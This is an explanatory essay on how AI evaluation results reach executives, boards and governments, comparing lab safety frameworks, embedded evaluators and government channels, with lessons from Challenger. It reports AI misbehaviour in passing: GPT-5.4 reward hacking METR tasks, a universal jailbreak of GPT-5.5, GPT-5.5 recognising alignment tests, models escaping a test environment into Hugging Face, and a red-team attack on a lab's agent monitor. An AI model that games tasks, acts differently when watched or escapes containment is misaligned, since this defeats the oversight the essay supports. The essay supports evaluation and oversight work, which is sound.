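# Should AI evaluators talk directly to the decision makers who use their results?

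## Who evaluates AI systems, and who decides what to do with the results?

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and how well their safeguards hold. Evaluators are the people or organisations that run the tests and report on the risk, but they seldom have the authority to act on what they find. Decision makers have that authority. They include the chief executive who can release a model or hold it back, the board above the chief executive, and the ministers, regulators and legislators who can set rules for a whole industry. Between evaluators and decision makers there is usually an intermediary, which is anyone who selects, rewrites, combines, checks or holds back findings before the decision maker gets them. An intermediary might be a head of safety who condenses forty pages into two, or a civil servant who writes the minister's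 brief.

Evaluators can also bypass intermediaries through a direct briefing, in which they present the findings to the decision maker and answer questions, in person or in writing. On a mediated route, the findings reach the decision maker only through one or more intermediaries. The choice matters because test results are not easy to interpret.

### From a score to a judgement

The simplest product of an evaluation is a score. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until that autumn. Scale tested about 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models generally got half the questions right, and the best model got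 about 67%.

A model's test score depends partly on which questions were in the set. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. By the usual formula, a rival that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so its higher rank may well be luck.

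Other evaluations estimate something nobody can count directly. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, the estimate was around 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher at METR (2026) worried that people were drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support, and corrected the idea that the model could work alone for that long. The figure measures how much human labour the model can replace, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

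Estimates can also change after closer review. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through reward hacking, exploiting shortcuts in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours (OpenAI, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026).

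Findings about safeguards are even harder to express as a number. Expert testers at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden hacking help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. How alarming that is depends on who might attack and on their skill and budget. OpenAI warns that safeguards look stronger than they are if testers imitate too weak an attacker, and that the problem looks worse than it is if they spend far more than a real attacker could. Budget also affects tests of capability. When AISI raised the limit in one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

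In all of these cases, there is a gap between what is tested and the danger itself. Nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helps, so evaluators measure something related, such as whether the model can supply a sound laboratory protocol, or whether people plan better with it than without it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls such measures proxies and warns that overstating them leads to misinformed decisions. Someone then has to judge what the proxy implies about the risk. OpenAI calls a single test an "evaluation" and the broader judgement an "assessment", which may also rest on documents and interviews. Official guidance covers this judgement in less detail. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, tells evaluators to settle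 the purpose of a test before running it, but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

### Who tests and who decides

Developers' own teams evaluate their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, its member companies typically do this in two stages. Staff first assess what dangerous capabilities a model has, then whether the planned safeguards are enough. Outside assessors can add to either stage. The in-house teams know the model best, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outsiders.

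These outside evaluators include the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients, and METR. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and tokens from developers. It has tested some models in partnership with their developers and others, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with no company involvement. Outsiders need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and the terms vary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme of November 2026 appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

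Government institutes are the third kind of evaluator. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, they can draw on national security information that private testers lack. The international network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, with very unequal funding. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). None of these bodies issues safety certificates. AISI thought the science was too young for that when it wrote up its early lessons, and Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions about the state of the science remained in autumn 2026.

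Executives at AI developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add first. Many follow a safety framework, a policy the developer publishes that sets out which safeguards different test results require and who decides. Executives can also hold a model back. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes a White House official who said that companies in a dire enough situation have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Governments decide on regulation. California and dozens of countries want to require audits by AI evaluators, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government must itself analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which assumes that someone in government can interpret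 the results.

The time available limits how thorough an evaluation can be. AISI has sketched three tiers of testing: automated tests that take one to two weeks, including the write-up, but give low confidence; a middle tier with some manual work; and deep investigations that can take several weeks. A chief executive who wants to release a model soon gets results from the first tier.

If everyone agreed in advance which results would trigger which safeguards, it would hardly matter who reported the results. AISI has described a version of this as its long-term aim, with each threshold tied to a set of tests and to results that would count as crossing it. Until such thresholds cover the hard cases, somebody has to explain what a borderline result means. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, France's evaluation institute,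 advises evaluators to ask at the outset which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. Evaluators who have never met the decision maker have to guess the answers.

### What an intermediary does

Intermediaries translate evaluators' results for decision makers. Most ministers can't use "a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes". An intermediary could fairly tell them that the system "succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person most of an afternoon", as long as the wide uncertainty interval is included. "It can work unsupervised for five hours" is shorter and easier to remember, but it is wrong because the hours measure how long the tasks take a person.

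Evaluators also combine results from different kinds of tests. AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, so somebody has to consider those scores together with experts' attempts to break the safeguards and studies of what people can do with the model's help. When several organisations have tested the same model, each may have only some of the results.

An intermediary can also check quality. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but a board would want to know that the argument was inadequate and could hardly have worked that out for itself.

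Every summary involves filtering, which means leaving out what seems less important. An aide with room for one line about DualChem could report the average score, or that models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, the result that most surprised Scale's research lead. Both lines would be true, but they would give a minister different concerns.

Evaluators can have good reasons to withhold information. ISED lists question sets with weapons information, methods for breaking safeguards, and test questions that would be useless once developers had trained on them. The guide therefore varies the level of detail by audience, with the least for the public, more for trusted bodies such as governments, and detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, for the developer. Evaluators can also have worse reasons, and outsiders may struggle to tell the difference.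 CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

One office may do several of these jobs, and the evaluator may do some of them too, so arrangements can range from "direct" to "mediated". METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 falls between the two. METR tested models shared by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, combined the results with company information and published research, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version, which the companies had no right to approve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was thus fairly direct for the companies, but a legislator who relied on the public text got it after redactions. Timing also affects how direct an arrangement is. OpenAI's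 published principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), so the company can hear of a problem well before a regulator does.

### Four yardsticks

Accuracy is how closely the decision maker's belief, after hearing the report, matches what the evidence supports. A flawless report therefore scores badly if the minister misreads it. An arrangement can also score well on accuracy without affecting any decision. For example, an executive who correctly understands that an AI system's time horizon is between two and twenty hours may decide that the evidence is too imprecise to act on.

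Capture occurs when an evaluator's work bends towards the interests of the body it assesses, serves or depends on. It can accompany better information. The four companies gave METR raw records of their models' reasoning and a wide range of internal facts that no outsider could have obtained from public sources. METR also disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected the process. It let companies leave the exercise silently, set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check the judgement calls behind them.

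Advocacy drift is a gradual move from reporting findings to pressing for a particular decision. It differs from capture, and an evaluator who avoids one can still fall into the other. For example, an evaluator who has no ties to any developer and takes nobody's money might come to believe that a pause is urgent. Over a year of meetings with a regulator, the evaluator might move the alarming results to the front of the slides and the reassuring ones to an appendix, giving the regulator a slanted account.

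Uptake is whether a finding changes what the decision maker does. Evaluators want uptake, but a false finding can also change decisions, and the conditions that increase uptake may expose the evaluator to pressure. In November 2026, former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Some observers thought this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, ABC News reported.

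### The case on each side

Much of the disagreement is about where the worst errors get in: between the evaluator and the decision maker, or with the evaluator.

Supporters of direct briefing argue that information is lost when results pass through intermediaries. The person who ran the test knows which tasks were in it, how large the budget was, and which successes the reviewers threw out and why. A decision maker's best question is often one that nobody anticipated when writing the summary, and an intermediary who was not there can only go back to the paper. Intermediaries may also have a stake in the answer. For example, a manager who summarizes a worrying result for the board may have promised the board a launch date. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, "to avoid our findings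 being taken out of context". Direct contact also lets evaluators hear what the decision maker is weighing and design the next test around it.

Those who favor an intermediary between evaluators and decision makers argue first that a single evaluation can easily be wrong. A chief executive briefed on METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 would have heard a figure twice as high as the one that survived review. METR caught the problem itself, but evaluators are badly placed to find holes in their own reasoning, and a listener who cannot judge the method may judge the speaker's confidence instead. An intermediary who has read five evaluations can tell the decision maker if one is an outlier. Distance also protects evaluators, who have less to lose from reporting an unwelcome finding if they don't depend on being invited back. This is a practical worry because the field is small. Curi found that some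 White House officials and AI executives already regard the testing groups as too close to the leading companies, while AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from the leading labs are well suited to the work.

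## How do evaluation results reach decision makers today?

Most evaluation results come from the company that built the model, and the company's safety framework sets out how they reach its senior decision makers. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and revise them often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023.

### OpenAI: through an advisory group

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on every frontier model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff put the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee with members from across the company.

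When a model crosses an indicative threshold, the group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and decides whether the model really has the capability. If the group can't tell, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. If it concludes that the model has the capability, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, on how the harm could happen, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or propose stricter conditions.

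The recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The framework specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster", so although it has a great deal of influence over what the chief executive hears, it has no say in what happens if the chief executive disagrees.

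The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. However, the framework doesn't require leadership to send the committee every Capabilities Report before a launch, so directors may not ask for a report unless they already suspect a problem.

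In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. It refers readers to the 2025 document for details of who approves a release. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee the largest risks.

These arrangements may soon change. OpenAI was preparing another version of its main framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is also unclear how the work is now staffed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring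 developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That would bring findings to leadership earlier. Most reports are now due before release, when the company has already paid for the training and may have a launch date in mind.

### Anthropic: the report and its critics go up together

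The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 relies on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

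The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about development and release. Anthropic's executives get the specialists' own report with the criticisms attached, while OpenAI's get a committee's recommendation and its reasons. An executive who reads the criticisms can see where the company's experts disagree, but some disagreements will have disappeared by then because the authors can revise the draft in response to comments.

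Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect a majority of the board, normally get the report after the decision. The two executives must "promptly" share the report, the comments and their decision with both bodies. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if a large part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors are already creating. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's release, on conditions that include telling the public, but it doesn't require the board's approval.

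The trustees no longer depend entirely on the finished report. The change log from Anthropic (2026) shows that since April the trust has had a right to regular briefings, can request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy doesn't specify who gives the briefings. The trustees would have something close to direct briefing only if they heard from the people who ran the tests, not just from the executives.

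Evaluators at Anthropic have some protection against a misleading summary. At least 200 employees get the final report without redactions, so people who know the results can check how the report uses them. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on such reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. This reporting channel is the clearest route from an ordinary evaluator to the board in either company's policy, but it is meant for policy breaches, so an evaluator who simply thinks the executives have misread a test result might not be able to use it.

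### Google DeepMind: internal councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. Staff run early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one. Under the February 2025 version, governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviewed the plan for responding to a warning and judged whether the case for release was adequate. That version named councils, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic name the chief executive, so it is harder for an outsider to tell which person at Google DeepMind makes the final decision.

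Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all leave themselves discretion over when outsiders should test a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

### The terms for outside evaluators

METR's work illustrates the need for consent. It has produced 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers.

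A developer can affect a finding before anyone writes it down, by deciding what the evaluator may look at. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, a software connection that carries prompts in and answers out, but some get more access. In evaluations since GPT-5, for example, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, access to reasoning traces, which are records of its models' intermediate thinking.

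Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to a model's reasoning is useful. To see whether the model would deliberately underperform, Apollo created a situation in which high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. From the answers alone, Apollo could have told a decision maker that the model didn't underperform, but not that it often seemed to recognise the test.

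Contracts cover the rest. Charnock and colleagues list the contracts' main subjects as access, the handling of confidential information, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Developers worry about losing trade secrets and about evaluators finding something embarrassing or unlawful. To address this, developers can supervise evaluators, limit what they take off the premises or require a cooling-off period.

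Anthropic has published its terms for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers get a private copy, which Anthropic may redact only as needed to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether Anthropic's redactions from the public version were reasonable. Anthropic must hold a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at other times.

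The review is a weaker check on the company's leaders because it comes late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. The executives have usually made their decision by then, and the directors may have had the company's report for more than a month before they see the criticism. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

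Redactions can leave people outside the company with little information to judge by, as happened when Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from a METR report in November 2026.

### Evaluators inside the building

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. An evaluator who notices something odd can ask the engineer responsible directly, while an evaluator with only API access would have to write to a contact at the company and wait.

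METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. The second was an investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to find out how the models had behaved.

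"Employee-like" overstates the access investigators had on that second visit. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for a small team to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A board member who heard only that independent experts had spent six days on site would probably have overestimated how much they could check.

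The findings went to the host companies, and METR published an account of each exercise. It is unclear whether the findings reached the directors. The two companies' frameworks predate the evaluation arrangements and do not require an embedded evaluator to brief the board. Proposals for such a requirement are only now appearing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access.

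Anthropic began giving independent evaluators employee-level access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) sets out the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

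OpenAI's pilot followed on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and allowing time between finding a problem and publishing it.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Accenture, a consulting firm, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years, whereas METR takes no payment for its assessments. Embedded evaluators can therefore already have very different reasons to stay on good terms with their hosts.

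### Routes to governments

Britain has the shortest formal route. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a finding can go from the tester to the responsible minister without leaving the department. AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had an even shorter one, because its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In an ordinary department, senior officials and the minister's private office decide what goes into the minister's papers, and they can shorten a finding or hold it until a better moment. A company can also affect what ministers learn by limiting AISI's access to an unreleased model. (In the United States, CAISSI's route to the White House was itself in dispute in late 2026.)

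The European Union depends more on reports from the companies. Developers that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI send a report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. The code also requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test the models, with some exceptions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company considers at least every six months whether its report on its most capable models needs an update. It can skip the update if the models' abilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

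The AI Office can also receive warnings that no developer has edited. Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it doesn't have to do any of this. However, the experts need evidence to form a suspicion, and the best evidence is usually inside the companies.

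Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework that describes how it uses outside assessors. Decision makers can learn from the audit whether a company has met these obligations, but they may learn little about how dangerous its newest model is. A yearly audit could also easily miss a model that is released and withdrawn between audits.

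### A report that combines the evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the most indirect of these routes. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. They read the published research, including evaluators' results, and write a shared account of what AI systems can do, what the risks are and how well the known safeguards work. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. The second full edition came out in February 2026. The report doesn't recommend policies, leaving those decisions to ministers.

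A minister who reads the report can see how a startling result compares with the rest of the field, but gets less detail and gets it later. A finding has to be public, or nearly so, before the report can include it, and it then appears only in the next edition or in one of the shorter updates between editions. That is soon enough for deciding whether a country needs a law on AI and biological weapons, but not for a decision about a model that a company wants to release next week.

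The table sets out where a finding can change or stop on each route.

| Route | Path of a finding | Who can alter or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive or a delegate | Staff choose what to put in the report. The group can decide that a threshold hasn't been crossed. Leadership can overrule or bypass the group, and the board can reverse leadership. |
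| Anthropic's own tests | Specialists, then internal critics, then the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and trust | Authors can revise the draft after criticism. The two executives can reject the assessment. The board and trust have a vote only when the case depends heavily on competitors' risks. |
| Google DeepMind's own tests (2025 framework) | Testing staff, then internal councils | Staff judge whether a model is near a critical level. The councils can reject the response plan or the case for release. |
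| Outside test of an unreleased model | Evaluator, then developer, then the public | The developer can refuse or limit access and keep confidential details out of the public version. |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | METR, then Anthropic and the public | Anthropic can redact within agreed categories but can't veto publication. METR can criticise the redactions. |
| British government | AISI, then senior officials, then ministers | Developers can limit access. Officials can condense or delay a finding. |
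| EU, company reports | Developer and its evaluators, then the AI Office | The developer writes the report and decides when it needs updating. |
| EU, expert alerts | Scientific panel, then the AI Office | The panel can decide against an alert. The Commission can decline to act on one. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | The developer chooses the auditor. The law limits the audit to compliance. |
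| International AI Safety Report | Published studies, then expert authors, then governments | Developers and evaluators can keep results private. The authors decide what to include and how much weight to give it. |

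## What gets lost when a risk finding is passed along?

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption," in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes it on without the evidence. The next person treats the conclusion as fact and builds on it. After two or three steps, the people at the top have a firm statement but can't tell how much confidence the evidence supports.

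March and Simon didn't consider this misconduct, since an organisation in which everybody read the raw data would never get anything done. Economists have built formal models in which an intermediary makes a report more informative. But the recipient can hardly check the conclusion, so they have to go by how much they trust the sender. The sender gains influence, because whoever turns the evidence into a conclusion has partly made the decision that rests on it. March and Simon expected this to happen closer to the source when the data are complex and the organisation has no good shared language for them. Both conditions fit AI evaluation fairly well. By the time a testing team writes "the model did not reach the threshold", it may already have left out most of the uncertainty.

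Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report gives four supporting arguments, two of which conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four arguments can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, provided they don't all depend on the same assumption. A director who hears only "very unlikely" doesn't know to ask whether the arguments share an assumption.

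### One result, two true summaries

In an invented example, an evaluator checks whether an AI model helps beginners with laboratory work by asking 80 of them to attempt a test task. Twelve of the 40 who have the model's help complete it (30%), compared with six of the 40 who work without it (15%). The difference is 15 percentage points.

With groups this small, chance could explain a lot of that. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the evaluator repeated the trial, is

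$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{40}} \approx 0.092$$

or about 9 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from about −3 to 33 points. The model might do nothing, or even get in the way slightly, or it might enable an extra third of novices to succeed.

One manager summarises the trial as "no significant effect", which is true because the interval includes zero. Another writes "success doubled with the model's help", which is also true. A board would probably approve the release after reading the first summary, but might not after reading the second.

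The next person to shorten the message is likely to make it false. "No significant effect" becomes "the model doesn't help novices", which the trial can't show. Even if the model did raise success from 15% to 30%, a trial of this size would fail to reach significance more than half the time. "Success doubled" becomes "the model doubles the risk", but the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.8 to 4.8, and the task was only a proxy for the danger. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would have run from about 9 to 21 percentage points, and the two managers would have had much less room to differ.

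"Twelve of 40 succeeded with the model and six of 40 without, too few to tell no effect from a large one" is short enough for any briefing, but it is unwelcome to someone who has to decide by Friday. An evaluator at the briefing could insist on including it, though an executive who keeps asking "so is it safe or not?" may push the evaluator into giving one of the short versions too.

Sometimes the uncertainty is missing from the original study. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. Researchers had reported 75% of the results without any estimate of how much they might vary. This omission can hide differences in risk. By one common rule, a hiring process is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Two tools might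 both average 85% on this measure, but the one whose results vary more can be over 60% more likely to fall below 80%. If a study gives only the averages, an intermediary who passes them on accurately will make the two tools look equally safe.

### Fifteen chains of strangers

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) tested what happens when people pass on risk information by word of mouth. The topic was triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on. There were 15 chains, most with about ten people. The researchers transcribed every conversation, identified 61 separate pieces of information, and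 tracked each one down the chains.

In one chain, described as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People along the way also added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, a piece of information was most likely to disappear in the first two positions. After that, the chance of losing it settled at around 20% per step. In AI evaluation, there may be only two or three people between the tester and the chief executive, but even a chain that short includes the steps at which people in the experiment dropped the most information.

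By the end of a chain, people had absorbed an attitude to triclosan but very little information about it. The researchers classified each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral, and the reassuring ones disappeared faster than the alarming ones. Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on more of the alarming material, although the correlation was modest (0.25). Listeners shifted their views a little under halfway towards the slant of what they had heard.

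Intermediaries may play down a danger instead of exaggerating it. The participants tended to bend the message towards what they already believed, and they were fairly worried about chemicals to begin with. In the researchers' computer simulations, a neutral message drifted towards alarm in a worried group and towards reassurance in a relaxed one. A chain of managers who all expect a launch to go well should therefore produce a reassuring summary, even if none of them intends to mislead anybody.

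The participants were also strangers without notes or expertise, and nothing depended on whether they got it right, so a safety team that sends a written report up the hierarchy should lose far less. The researchers didn't let anyone at the end of a chain question the person who had read the articles, so they didn't measure how much a direct briefing would have preserved. One result suggests that a decision maker who talks to the evaluator would still hear only a selection. The first speakers had all read the same six articles, but on average 53% of what one of them mentioned was missing from what another mentioned (87% by the tenth position).

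### The engineers and the shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, learned that on the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it.

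Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold. On the coldest launch until then, the joints had been at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas had got past O-rings. The forecast was now much colder. On a conference call with NASA managers, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, criticized the reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. Its engineers kept objecting, but four Thiokol executives made the decision without them, after one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launch.

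The final decision belonged to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, two levels above the Marshall managers. Thiokol's approval reached the people who made that decision, but according to the commission, they didn't know that the company had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it after their bosses had given way.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found the same kind of gap in NASA's estimates of the shuttle's reliability. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of a main engine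 failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 missions.

Feynman suggested that managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or believed their own figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Direct contact would help much more in the second case.

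The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision makers had known all the facts. A five-minute call from one of the engineers would at least have let Moore know there was a serious dispute, which was the most important thing for him to know and the one thing left out along the formal route. This is a strong argument for letting evaluators talk directly to decision makers when they disagree with the people in between.

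But the engineers did speak directly to several managers that night, and failed to persuade them. When the managers asked Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, to quantify the danger, he couldn't. The engineers also left out some of their best evidence, the flights without O-ring damage. The discussion centred on flights with damage, and because some of those had taken place in warm weather, temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the commission included all the flights, it found O-ring damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The engineers had a much better case than they presented, and a competent outsider with a day to check the data might well have noticed.

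Thiokol had even briefed NASA headquarters directly about the O-rings in August 1985. The commission judged that the briefing contained enough detail to require corrective action before the next flight. But Thiokol, whose people knew the joint best, presented the evidence along with its conclusion that it was safe to keep flying while work on the joint continued, and NASA accepted that conclusion.

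### What developers leave out of their reports

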